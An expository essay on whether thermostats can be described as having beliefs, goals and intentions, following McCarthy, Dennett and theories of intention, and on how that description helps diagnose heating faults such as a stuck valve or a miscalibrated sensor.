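# Thermostats described as believing and intending, and how the description explains their faults

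## How a thermostat works, and three ways to describe it

A thermostat senses temperature and switches heating or cooling equipment to hold that temperature near a chosen value. People often describe it as they would a person, saying that it thinks the room is cold or wants 68 degrees. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a simple thermostat can properly count as having beliefs and a goal. He conceded that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he chose it because its mechanism is simple enough to show exactly what the mental words commit a speaker to. He also thought such words could help with repairs, since a person can often trace a fault by asking what the machine wrongly believes before looking inside for the cause.

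Judging that claim requires some detail about the mechanism.

### The parts and the loop

The simplest household thermostat controls only heating. Its sensor is a bimetallic strip, made of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends. In a typical wall unit, the strip forms a coil. The inner end is attached to a post, which the user turns with a lever to choose the desired temperature, called the set point. The free end carries an electrical contact that faces a fixed contact across a small gap. As the room cools, the free end moves toward the fixed contact. When the two contacts touch, they complete a circuit, a valve opens and the furnace burns gas.

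A thermostat has to compare the room's temperature with the setting. In a mechanical thermostat, no separate part does this. The lever shifts the contact one way and warmth shifts it the other, so the remaining gap depends on the difference between the room's temperature and the setting. An electronic thermostat senses the temperature with a thermistor, a component whose electrical resistance varies with temperature, and calculates the difference in a circuit.

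The rest of the loop lies outside the thermostat. The furnace warms the air, the air warms the coil, and the coil opens the contacts again. An open window or a sunny afternoon changes how long this takes, but the thermostat responds only to the temperature at its sensor.

A thermostat that switched at exactly 68°F would flick the furnace on and off continually as the temperature wavered around that figure. Designers therefore separate the two switching points. McCarthy's thermostat acts one degree either side of its setting, and with a set point of 68°F that gives the following rule, where T is the temperature at the sensor:

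- if T is 67 or below, the heat goes on;
- if T is 69 or above, the heat goes off;
- if T is between 67 and 69, the heat stays as it was.

The range in the third line is the dead band. Engineers also call it the differential, or differential gap. Honeywell's manual *Automatic Control* gives a cooling example in which a valve opens at 78°F and closes at 76°F. In the coil thermostat, a small magnet produces the same effect by holding the contacts together until the coil has warmed enough to pull them apart.

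Because of the dead band, the temperature alone does not determine whether the furnace is running. At 68°F the furnace may be on or off, depending on which switching point the room passed last.

### One heating cycle

Suppose it is a cold evening, the furnace is off, and the room stands at 70°F.

| Room temperature | Contacts | Furnace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70, falling | open | off |
| 68, falling | open | off |
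| 67, falling | close | starts |
| 66.6, lowest point | closed | on |
| 68, rising | closed | on |
| 69, rising | open | stops |
| 69.4, highest point | open | off |
| 68, falling | open | off |

The figures 66.6 and 69.4 are illustrative. Some drift is normal, but how far a real room drifts depends on the house. Radiators take time to heat up, so the room keeps cooling after the furnace starts, and they stay hot after the furnace stops. Honeywell attributes the overshoot and undershoot to the thermostat's inability to keep up with changes in temperature. Many thermostats reduce the overshoot with an anticipator, a tiny heater beside the coil that runs whenever the furnace does. It warms the coil slightly ahead of the room, so the contacts open early.

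### Purpose without a mind

The idea that a device like a thermostat has a purpose of its own, beyond those of its builders, goes back to a wartime essay. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tried to define purpose only by how an object responds to its surroundings. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but the essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms.

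Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition that the object reaches in relation to something else. Many machines don't meet this definition. A clock, for example, runs in an orderly way and serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move toward any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does meet the definition, because it uses negative feedback. The gap between its position and its target controls what it does next, and the correction shrinks the gap.

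Their essay also describes how feedback goes wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard, overshoot further the other way and eventually miss the light altogether. They compared this with the movements of patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, it swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. A thermostat overshoots in a milder way, since its half-degree swings repeat without growing.

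A thermostat clearly fits the essay's scheme, although the essay does not discuss thermostats. Together with its furnace, which supplies the energy, a thermostat is active, purposeful and governed by feedback. The thermostat in the example is also non-predictive, because it responds to the current temperature at its sensor, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. The 1943 definition therefore already gives the thermostat a goal and an error measured from that goal, but not beliefs.

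### The same cycle from three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described machines as having beliefs. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. His main example was a chess-playing computer, and he did not mention thermostats. McCarthy thought Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very close to his own. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an article for general readers, McCarthy applied each stance to a thermostat.

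From the **physical stance**, one predicts a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. In the evening's cycle, the air cools, the two metals in the coil contract by different amounts, and the coil's free end moves toward the fixed contact. Near the end of its travel, the magnet's pull exceeds the coil's resistance and the contacts snap shut. Current flows, the valve opens, and gas burns. Later the coil warms until it pulls free of the magnet. This account involves neither anyone's comfort nor the set point as such, and the number 67 appears only as the temperature at which one force overtakes another. To calculate that temperature in advance, one would need to know the metals, the stiffness of the coil and the strength of the magnet, and one would have to start again for a thermostat with a thermistor.

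Someone taking the **design stance** predicts what a thing will do from what its makers designed it to do, assuming that it works. Anyone who has read the instruction leaflet knows that with the lever at 68 the heat will come on at 67 and go off at 69. This description is the same whether the thermostat uses a coil or a thermistor. McCarthy observed that it should not be too hard to figure out how to set a thermostat, however it works inside. One can also apply the stance to the functions of the parts. Dennett gave the example of a radio engineer who reads a wiring diagram and predicts what a circuit will do by assuming that each component performs its function. A thermostat's diagram would have boxes for the sensor, the switch and so on. Either way, the prediction is good only as long as the parts work as designed.

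Taking the **intentional stance** toward a thing means attributing beliefs and goals to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. Dennett later set out the procedure in a lecture, "True Believers", in which he discussed thermostats. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of the published chapter, quotes his steps. One first decides to treat the object as a rational agent. One then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, one predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

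By this procedure, the thermostat should have beliefs about whether the living room is too cold, too hot or all right, because it has a sensor on the wall there. It should want the room to be all right, because its purpose is to keep the room comfortable. On the cold evening, it believes at 67°F that the room is too cold, and it calls for heat. As the room warms back through 68°F, it believes the room is all right and changes nothing. At 69°F it believes the room is too hot and shuts off the heat.

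This version leaves out the thermostat's last action. At 68°F, the thermostat has the same belief whether the temperature is rising with the furnace on or falling with the furnace off. The belief and the goal together predict when the thermostat will act, but to know whether the furnace is running, one also has to know which action came last.

All three descriptions fit the same evening, and a person can switch between them freely. Dennett considered the choice practical. For his chess computer, he suggested the intentional stance for someone playing against it, the design stance for someone redesigning it, and the physical stance for someone repairing it. He also thought the ascribed states could be called beliefs, "belief-analogues" or information without changing the calculation.

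### The principle of rationality

The intentional stance relies on an assumption that *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* calls the principle of rationality. McCarthy wrote, "It will do what it thinks will achieve its goals."

The principle predicts an action only when combined with a goal and a belief. Strictly, it also needs a link between them and the action. To get from "the room is too cold" and "the room should be all right" to the conclusion that the thermostat should turn on the heat, we must also assume that turning on the heat warms rooms. Dennett, discussing a mouse that avoids a cat, pointed out that we can either credit a creature with a belief of the form "if A, then B" or suppose that it simply follows a rule leading from A to B, and the predictions are the same. For a thermostat, the rule seems the more natural choice, because the connection between cold and heating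 is wired in and nothing in the device could revise it.

"Rational" here describes only the step from beliefs and goals to action. The goals don't have to be sensible, and McCarthy said they need no justification as rational. A thermostat with its lever at 85°F has a goal that few people would share, but it pursues that goal as rationally as any other. The principle doesn't require true beliefs either. Dennett judged the rational move by the information a system has, and explicitly included misinformation. A thermostat that heats a warm room because its sensor reads low is therefore still doing what it thinks will achieve its goal.

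### Belief and goal

A belief and a goal can both fail to match the room, but each mismatch needs a different remedy. Two situations illustrate this. In both, the thermostat is set to 68°F, the contacts are closed, and the furnace is burning.

In the first case, the room and the sensor are both at 66°F. The thermostat correctly believes that the room is too cold. Its goal is unmet, but neither the goal nor the thermostat is faulty. The room needs to warm up, and the furnace is already heating it.

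In the second case, the room is at 70°F, but a draught from inside the wall keeps the sensor at 66°F. The thermostat again believes the room is too cold, but this time the belief is false. The fault is in the belief, so the fix is to make the sensor's temperature match the room's. Running the furnace longer only makes the room hotter and the belief less accurate.

Dennett built this asymmetry between beliefs and goals into his conditions for having beliefs. He argued that talk of belief applies only to systems whose beliefs are mostly true, and that an individual belief is open to criticism when the evidence does not support it. An unmet goal is not a mistake in the same way, so a thermostat is not in error just because the room is colder than its setting.

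A state in the thermostat counts as its belief only if the switch responds to it. Many wall thermostats have a second thermometer on the outer case for people to read. In the draughty room it might well show 70°F. That reading is correct, and the thermometer is part of the thermostat, but the switch does not respond to it, so the thermostat does not believe it. Dennett made a similar point about a man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read. The man has the information in a sense, but it cannot guide what he does.

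Telling a belief from a goal by watching behaviour alone is harder than the two situations suggest. Suppose we can observe only that the room is at 70°F and the furnace is on. The draught would explain this, but so would a user having moved the lever to 72°F. The heat would then come on at 71°F or below, and the thermostat would be right that the room is too cold for that setting. Dennett described the same difficulty with people. A man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and shows that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett thought we can resolve this circularity in the long run because people generally believe and want what they ought to in their circumstances. With a thermostat, it is quicker to check the lever.

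## Which beliefs, goals and intentions a thermostat can be given

A belief about the room and a goal were enough to predict when the thermostat would act, but nothing so far prevents a speaker from ascribing other mental states to it. Someone could say that the thermostat also dislikes draughts, or that it turns on the heat at 67°F because it remembers last winter, and the furnace would still come on at the same times. In a 1979 paper, McCarthy set out rules for telling good ascriptions from bad ones and tried them on the thermostat.

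### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a mental quality to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. He thought ascriptions to a thermostat were legitimate but only modestly useful. In his view, mental terms were easiest to apply to machines of known structure but most useful for machines whose structure people know very incompletely.

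An ascription gives information about a machine only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from its earlier or later states, from the state it would have in other conditions, or from the states of other machines. "It believes the room is too cold" does this, because it can be true of a thermostat now and false an hour later. "It believes in warmth" would be equally true of every thermostat at every moment, so it gives no information about the state of any of them.

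### Assigning beliefs to states

If we know how a machine works, we can list its possible states and write down what it believes in each. McCarthy's notation for this is B(s,p), which means that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. His simplest assignment for a thermostat uses three sentences. With a set point of 68°F, and with T as the temperature at the sensor, it comes to this:

- B(s, "The room is too cold") is true when T is 67 or below;
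- B(s, "The room is too hot") is true when T is 69 or above;
- B(s, "The room is OK") is true when T is between 67 and 69.

The thermostat also has one goal, "The room should be OK", which is the same in every state.

McCarthy let the person describing a thermostat state its beliefs in any convenient language, and he did not assume that the machine stores sentences. For the same reason, he saw no need to say that a thermostat understands the concept "too cold". The words "too" and "cold" are parts of the describer's sentence, and nothing in the thermostat has to correspond to each of them.

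B(s,p) is a structural definition, which means it depends on the machine's state and not on what the machine does. If someone cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace, the furnace stays off as the room cools, and its behaviour gives no sign that anything has registered the cold. But the thermostat's coil still bends and its contacts still close. McCarthy wanted to say that this thermostat knows the room is too cold, partly because saying so might help whoever has to fix it.

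Each definition of belief, B, is written for one kind of machine. A general definition would have to take any machine in any surroundings and determine what it believes in each of its states. McCarthy could not see how to write such a definition and thought it impossible. The difficulty arises even with two thermostats, because the state that counts as "too cold" is a bend in a metal strip in one and an electrical resistance in the other.

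He therefore proposed a **second-order definition**, which uses a predicate that applies to other predicates. An ordinary predicate such as B applies to states and sentences. His second-order predicate, β(W,M,B), is true when B is a "good" notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. B is good if it gives the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have. Even a good B can give a false belief to a thermostat in a draught.

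In practice, β is a list of tests for criticising a proposed assignment, and more than one assignment may pass. McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram, where the solver guesses a cipher and accepts it if it turns the text into a plausible message. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the cryptogram is very short. A thermostat is like a very short cryptogram because it has so few states and only two outputs, so we should expect more than one assignment to pass, and at least two do.

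### The thermostat against McCarthy's criteria

McCarthy listed seven criteria and called them somewhat vague. The table applies them to the three-belief assignment.

| Criterion | Result for the thermostat |
| --- | --- |
| The beliefs include obvious consequences of one another | Hardly applies, since the thermostat does no reasoning |
| New beliefs come from observation, from messages or from earlier beliefs | Met, with a difficulty about the lever |
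| The beliefs are consistent | Met |
| The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | Met at 67°F and 69°F, but not enough to explain what happens between them |
| What the machine asserts is among its beliefs | Depends on how we read the signal to the furnace |
| The machine has beliefs about itself where we need them | None needed |
| The assignment uses as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour | Met |

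McCarthy said the three beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another. That is an odd reason, since a room can't be both too hot and too cold. A better reason is that the assignment never gives the thermostat more than one of the three at a time.

The thermostat's beliefs come from its sensor, as they should, but the lever poses a difficulty because moving it can change them too. If the room is at 70°F and someone turns the setting from 68 to 72, the thermostat's belief changes from "too hot" to "too cold", although the sensor has detected nothing new. The criterion also allows beliefs to arrive as messages, so we could count the lever's movement as a message. But it would be a strange one, because it changes what the thermostat believes about the room without carrying any information about the room.

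**Rational action.** An assignment of beliefs and goals to a machine is better the more of the machine's behaviour it explains as doing what the machine believes will achieve its goals. This explanation works well at the thermostat's two switching points but fails between them, and whether the thermostat can be given intentions depends on that failure.

McCarthy wrote that a thermostat that believes the room is too cold sends the furnace a message saying so, but then wrote that it communicates only commands. The second description fits the coil thermostat better. Its contacts stay closed, and current keeps flowing, until the room reaches 69°F. If that current meant "The room is too cold", the thermostat would still be asserting this at 68°F while believing that the room was OK. McCarthy allowed a machine to assert what it doesn't believe only if we also give it a goal that involves lying.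 If the current is just a command to heat, the thermostat doesn't need such a goal.

If two assignments of beliefs account for the same outputs and internal changes, and one only adds beliefs to the other, the smaller is preferable on grounds of economy. This rules out ascribing to a thermostat a dislike of draughts or a memory of last winter, and it rules out ascribing any beliefs to stones. Complexity does not justify ascribing beliefs to a machine either. McCarthy remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them.

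He also preferred an assignment that fits a whole family of machines to one that fits a single machine. He found some benefit here in the thermostat's case, because the beliefs vary less across all possible thermostats than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature do.

### Three beliefs, or a temperature and a setting

McCarthy also described a slightly more complex assignment, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. At 66°F with the lever at 68, it believes "The temperature is 66" and "The temperature should be 68". The second is a goal, because he treats goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...".

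He was not sure which assignment was better, but said that considering errors in the thermometer would require giving the thermostat beliefs about what the temperature is. Suppose, for example, that the set point is 68°F and the sensor reads four degrees low.

| Room | Sensor | Three-belief assignment | Temperature belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 58 | "too cold": true | "58": false |
| 70 | 66 | "too cold": false | "66": false |
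| 72 | 68 | "OK": false | "68": false |
| 74 | 70 | "too hot": true | "70": false |

The sensor reads four degrees low in every row. With only three beliefs, the thermostat is mistaken at 70°F and 72°F but correct at 62°F and 74°F, so the error seems to come and go. We can use the three-belief assignment to identify a false verdict but not to describe the sensor's fault, whereas the temperature belief is four degrees too low in every row.

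The larger assignment also separates the thermometer reading from the setting. The contacts respond only to the difference between the two, so a reading of 66°F with the lever at 68°F produces the same "too cold" as a reading of 70°F with the lever at 72°F. If the room is at 70°F, the thermometer is wrong in the first case and right in the second, and only the larger assignment distinguishes the two cases. It also deals with the difficulty about the lever, because turning the lever now changes what the temperature should be without changing the belief about the room's temperature.

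The economy criterion does not settle the choice between the three-belief assignment and the larger one. Both explain the same signals to the furnace, and the larger one more or less contains the smaller, since "The temperature is 66" and "The temperature should be 68" obviously imply that the room is too cold. But as the room cools from 66°F to 60°F, the coil keeps bending, while under the three-belief assignment the thermostat's beliefs stay the same. McCarthy wanted internal changes to count as changes of belief where that was reasonable, which favours the larger assignment.

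Under his cautious rule for such cases, a machine definitely believes a sentence only if every reasonably good assignment of beliefs includes that one. By that rule, a thermostat at 66°F believes that the room is too cold. Whether it believes that the temperature is 66 depends on whether we count the three-belief assignment as reasonably good.

### What the thermostat does not believe

McCarthy gave the thermostat no other beliefs. It has no opinion about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo. It also has no beliefs about its own beliefs, so it can believe that the room is too hot without believing that it believes this. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* added that it does not believe that it is a thermostat.

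He also denied that it has any opinion about whether the heat is on. This is less obvious, because the furnace is normally burning when a coil thermostat's contacts are closed. But the closed contacts cause the heat and do not detect it. If the gas runs out, the furnace goes cold, but nothing in the thermostat changes and the contacts stay closed. A belief that the heat was on would therefore fail the requirement that beliefs come from observation, messages or earlier beliefs.

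### McCarthy on the word "intends"

Saying that a thermostat intends to warm the room is harder to justify than saying that it thinks the room is cold, though people say both about as readily. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* counts a machine as intending an action when we can credit it with the belief that it is going to try. The article limits the thermostat to three possible beliefs, all about the room and none about what the thermostat will attempt, so by this criterion it has no intentions. The temperature-and-setting assignment doesn't change this, because it adds no belief about the thermostat's own actions.

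McCarthy was more guarded in the 1979 paper. He proposed a set of axioms for intention, one of which would say that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He was tempted to equate intention with having these beliefs, but he didn't make that a definition, so a machine could still qualify in some other way. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong, whom he mentioned, wanted an intention to include something like a servo-mechanism, a commitment to perform the action one way or another. McCarthy thought several versions of intention might exist side by side. A thermostat that fails the belief test might therefore still have an intention in Armstrong's sense, if something in it amounts to a commitment.

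The same paper calls a machine's output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply this test, McCarthy imagined changing one part of a model while holding the others fixed. For the thermostat, we would have to find a part that affects the furnace and that we can change without changing the thermostat's belief or goal.

### The state that persists at 68°F

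Neither assignment includes one part of the thermostat's state, which is whether its contacts are closed. At 68°F, the belief and the goal are the same whether the furnace is on or off. The temperature-and-setting assignment also gives the same result in both cases, "The temperature is 68" and "The temperature should be 68". Only the contacts differ, because they record which of the two switching points the thermostat reached last.

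We could put this memory into the beliefs by saying that the thermostat believes "The room needs heat" when its contacts are closed and "The room does not need heat" when they are open. This assignment, which McCarthy did not consider, does very well on economy and rational action because it has only two beliefs and accounts for the furnace at every temperature. But it does so by separating belief from observation, since the thermostat can have opposite beliefs about two rooms that its sensor detects as the same temperature.

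The other option is to call the memory an intention. As the temperature rises, the thermostat would intend to keep heating until 69°F. The changed-part test partly supports this, because opening the contacts stops the furnace even with the belief and the goal fixed at 68°F. But a wall switch also passes this test, and nobody says it has intentions, so the memory must resemble an intention in some other way as well.

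Whether a thermostat has a state that can be called an intention also depends on where the memory is. In the coil thermostat, a magnet holds the contacts together, so the memory is in the thermostat. McCarthy's description would also fit a thermostat that sends one message at 67°F and another at 69°F, while the furnace stores the last one. That thermostat would keep the room at the same temperature, but it would have no lasting state of its own to call an intention.

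### Intention as commitment

Some philosophers don't treat intention as a separate mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early theory of Donald Davidson's in which stating the intention behind an action only redescribes the action in terms of a reason. The reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. If we generously count the thermostat's wired-in link between cold and heating as the belief, we could say that it turns on the heat at 67°F with the intention of making the room OK. But the theory can't explain why the furnace can be either on or off at 68°F, because the thermostat's belief and attitude are the same in both cases and the theory adds no other state.

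Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, with a role in reasoning that desires do not have. If I only want to play basketball this afternoon, I still have to weigh that desire against my others. Once I intend to play, I normally regard the matter as settled. An intention in this sense controls what a person does, resists reconsideration, and prompts further reasoning about, for example, how to get to the court.

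Like an intention in Bratman's sense, the closed contacts control what happens (here, the furnace) and are stable. They stay closed even after the thermostat's belief changes from "too cold" to "OK", soon after the room passes 67°F. The dead band spares the furnace constant switching, much as a settled plan spares a person from reopening every decision. But the contacts prompt no further reasoning. Bratman also attributes stability to agents that could reconsider but normally don't, and a thermostat has no capacity to reconsider.

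Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned some of Bratman's ideas into formal logic. *Cohen and Levesque* (1994), a page from an online survey of theories of agency, lists seven properties that they required of intentions. A thermostat satisfies some of these trivially. For example, agents must not believe that they will fail, and need not intend every side effect they expect, but a thermostat has no beliefs about failure or side effects. It doesn't meet the more demanding requirements, because it doesn't work out ways to achieve its intentions, use them to exclude conflicting ones, or believe that they are possible.

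The central idea in the formal theory is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition. An agent has a persistent goal that φ when three things hold:

- it has chosen that φ will be true later;
- it believes that φ is not true now;
- it will not give up that choice before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

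Let φ be "The room is OK". At 66°F, the thermostat seems to have φ as a persistent goal. Just above 67°F, it comes to believe that the room is OK, so the second condition fails and it no longer has that goal. The furnace keeps burning for almost two more degrees, so this persistent goal explains why the heating starts but not why it continues.

"The room has reached 69" works better. It requires the temperature-and-setting assignment, since the thermostat must believe at 68°F that the room has not yet reached 69. The contacts then stay closed until it believes that the room has. What the thermostat lacks is the other way out, because it can't come to believe that the room will never reach 69. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call this kind of commitment blind: the agent keeps its intention until it believes it has achieved it. (BDI stands for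 belief, desire and intention.)

A persistent goal is still not an intention. Cohen and Levesque defined an intention to perform an action *a* as a particular kind of persistent goal:

(INTEND₁ x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))

In words, agent x has a persistent goal of having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. McCarthy's 1983 criterion also required this belief about one's own coming action, which the thermostat lacks.

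Creel and colleagues offer a weaker notion of intention that drops this belief. They were responding to objections from Munindar Singh, including that nobody could intentionally do the same thing twice in a row under the original definition, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that its object is not yet true, and the agent has just done the thing. To fix this, they tied each action to an outcome. A lumberjack, for example, intends a deeper cut with every stroke, so no two strokes have the same object. In their weak sense, an agent intends an outcome if it has a persistent goal of having done something that brings the outcome about, even if it has no complete plan.

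The thermostat comes close to having an intention, but it is committed at most to the room reaching 69°F, not to bringing this about itself. Suppose the furnace has run out of gas, the contacts are closed, and sunshine warms the room to 69°F. The contacts open exactly as they would have if the furnace had heated the room.

The word "intention" seems even odder when the room is cooling. The contacts stay open as the temperature falls from 69°F to 67°F, just as they stay closed while it rises. If closed contacts are an intention to heat the room to 69°F, open contacts should be an intention to leave the heat off until the room is too cold. Hardly anyone would ascribe that intention to a thermostat. While the room is warming, it is simpler to say that the heat last came on at 67°F and has not yet gone off. A person looking at the furnace learns as much from this as from "it intends to warm the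 room."

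## Repair cases: false belief, failed attempt or wrong setting

McCarthy claimed that people can often trace a machine's fault to a false belief, though he was thinking mainly of computer programs. He argued that the beliefs and goals we ascribe to a program are probably close to the structure its designer had in mind, so it may be easier to debug the program in those terms than from its listing. Once a person has diagnosed a false belief, McCarthy added, she needs to look inside the machine only far enough to find what caused the belief and how the machine represents it.

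McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. Such systems often stayed in use for years, and the people who fixed them often hadn't written them. He suggested four explanations for a user's complaint that the system won't run his program: the system may believe that the user doesn't want to run a program, that he has just run one, that he has used up his quota, or that his program needs something unavailable. McCarthy thought people could often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of the system's internal workings. Each explanation concerns information that the system must keep somewhere. A repairer who suspects the quota can compare the recorded figure with the user's actual usage, without reading the code that decides whose turn it is.

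McCarthy did not report how often this method worked. He described one fault in his own heating, which turned out not to be caused by a false belief.

### McCarthy's house

The heating in McCarthy's house had three thermostats. One upstairs and one downstairs signaled a central system to start and stop the flow of hot water to their areas. The third measured the temperature of the central hot-water reservoir and turned the furnace on and off to keep the temperature steady.

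When the upstairs became too hot, two false beliefs seemed possible. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was too cold upstairs and kept calling for hot water. Or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was too cold, in which case the furnace would have overheated the reservoir.

The furnace explanation seems weaker. Overheated water would have gone to both floors, but McCarthy mentioned trouble only upstairs. A working upstairs thermostat would also have stopped the flow once the rooms were warm enough. Hotter water might have made the rooms overshoot the set temperature by more, but it would not have kept them hot.

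A valve had stuck, and neither thermostat was mistaken. As McCarthy put it, the controller "tried" to turn off the water but "couldn't". A plumber found the fault on one visit and had to return about a replacement valve.

This was a **failed attempt**, a fault in which the belief and the goal are right but the action does not take effect. McCarthy had asked which belief was false, but neither was. The question could still have been useful, because ruling out both false beliefs would have directed attention to the valve. McCarthy's story shows that a person can describe a heating fault in terms of beliefs and attempts, but he did not say whether the description helped the plumber find the valve.

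McCarthy wrote, puzzlingly, that the *downstairs* controller tried to turn off the water, although it was the upstairs that was too hot. The same words appear in a draft of May 1976, the Stanford memo of March 1979 and the draft of April 1979, so this was not a misprint in a single copy. In the next paragraph of all three versions, the system couldn't turn off the flow of hot water upstairs, which rules out heat rising from an overheated ground floor. Either McCarthy wrote "downstairs" for "upstairs" and never noticed, or he meant a central control unit that was downstairs. His use of "controller" here instead of "thermostat" slightly favours the control unit, but the diagnosis is the same either way.

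### Trying, and knowing that one has failed

McCarthy's word "tried" suggests more than the house system could do. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he explained why we need the word for some machines. A machine may have several ways of achieving a goal, including ways we don't know about. If it does something unexpected that makes sense only in relation to the goal, he concluded, we have no choice but to say that it "is trying" or use a synonym.

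The controller in McCarthy's house had only one way to stop the water, so we can describe the fault completely by saying that the controller signalled the valve to close and the valve stayed open. "Tried" is a convenient shorthand for this, but by McCarthy's later criterion we don't need the word.

The system also had no information that its attempt had failed. McCarthy saw no reason to describe it as knowing that it couldn't turn off the water, and it couldn't report the failure or allow for it. He wanted a more advanced system that would check whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them, noting that plumbers were getting more expensive and microcomputers cheaper.

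The household adapted instead, turning off the whole system until the house had cooled and then letting both parts warm up together. McCarthy pointed out that the system could physically have done the same, though it lacked "the knowledge or the will". If a controller had done this, someone who didn't know about the stuck valve would have been baffled when the heat went off in a cold downstairs room, and "it's trying to stop the upstairs from overheating" would have explained why.

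### The cut wires

A stuck valve keeps the thermostat's signal from having any effect, while cut wires between the thermostat and the furnace stop the signal from arriving. McCarthy added the example of the cut wires to his account of thermostats after the 1976 draft. He thought that describing this thermostat as knowing that the room is too cold might help someone fix the system.

The description would help by narrowing the search. If the thermostat knows that the room is too cold and the furnace is off, the sensor is working and the fault is somewhere after it. A repairer who accepted this would not replace the thermostat.

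McCarthy's justification, which he called an "excuse", was that we are entitled to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. Considered only as parts, a thermostat, a furnace and two lengths of severed wire have nothing wrong with them, because each behaves as physics would lead us to expect. The system is broken only in relation to the job of heating the room, and that job also gives us a reason to say what the thermostat knows. The excuse would be weaker for a new thermostat in its box. Its coil also bends with the temperature, but it isn't controlling anything and doesn't need repair.

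### The candle and the electric blanket

A thermostat can also have a false belief when nothing is broken. McCarthy gave an example in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had dismissed the idea that thermostats have beliefs. We might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy considered this a proper use of the child's existing ideas about thinking.

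The child can predict what will happen, and work out some variations, without knowing about bimetallic strips or circuits. A cold cloth on the thermostat should have the opposite effect and start the furnace, while a candle at the far end of a large room should do very little. Someone who knows only that the thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor can make the same predictions, so the candle example does not show that the word "thinking" is necessary. McCarthy claimed only that it was a suitable word for a child.

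The makers of an electric blanket also used the word "think" in instructions for adults, which McCarthy quoted in his 1983 article. The owner was to put the control near the bed, in a place neither hotter nor colder than the room. On a radiator or a heated floor, the control would "think" the entire room was hot and lower the blanket's temperature, leaving the bed too cold. On a window sill in a cold draught, it would "think" the entire room was cold and make the bed too hot.

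McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks around "think". He admitted that most people can understand a thermostatic control without the word, but thought the manufacturer was probably right that it would help some users. He cited no tests of the instructions, so this was a guess.

Describing the fault as a false belief explains why the bed is cold when the control is in a hot place. It also suggests the remedy, which is to move the control and leave the blanket alone. The last step of McCarthy's method is to find what caused the belief, and that cause may therefore be outside the device, such as a candle or a radiator.

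### A sensor that reads 6°F high

In the candle and blanket cases, we already know why the thermostat's reading is wrong. A repairer usually starts with only an uncomfortable room. Suppose a room keeps cycling between 61 and 63°F, and the person who lives there wants 68. At least two different thermostats could be responsible:

- The lever is at 68, but the sensor reads 6°F high. The heat comes on when the sensor falls to 67, with the room at 61. It goes off when the sensor reaches 69, with the room at 63.
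- The sensor is accurate, but the lever is at 62. The heat comes on at 61 and goes off at 63.

In the belief-and-goal description, the misreading thermostat has the right goal but a false belief, while the sound thermostat has a true belief but the wrong goal. The table shows one cycle for each, ignoring the small overshoot.

| Room temperature | Furnace | Misreading thermostat believes | Sound thermostat believes |
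| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61, falling | starts | "67": false | "61": true |
| 62, rising | on | "68": false | "62": true |
| 63, rising | stops | "69": false | "63": true |
| 62, falling | off | "68": false | "62": true |

Nobody watching only the room and the furnace could tell which thermostat was on the wall. Waiting for different weather would not help either. To see why, let R be the room temperature, S the set point, and e the amount by which the sensor reads high. The sensor then reads R + e, and the thermostat follows these rules:

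- the heat goes on when R + e ≤ S − 1, which is the same as R ≤ (S − e) − 1;
- the heat goes off when R + e ≥ S + 1, which is the same as R ≥ (S − e) + 1.

The set point S and the sensor error e affect when the furnace switches only through the difference S − e. This difference is 62 in both of our cases (68 − 6 and 62 − 0), so the two thermostats switch at the same room temperatures on a mild day, on a freezing one, or with a window open. From a complete record of the room and the furnace, an observer could work out S − e but not S and e separately. A sensor reading 3°F low with the lever at 59 would also produce the same record.

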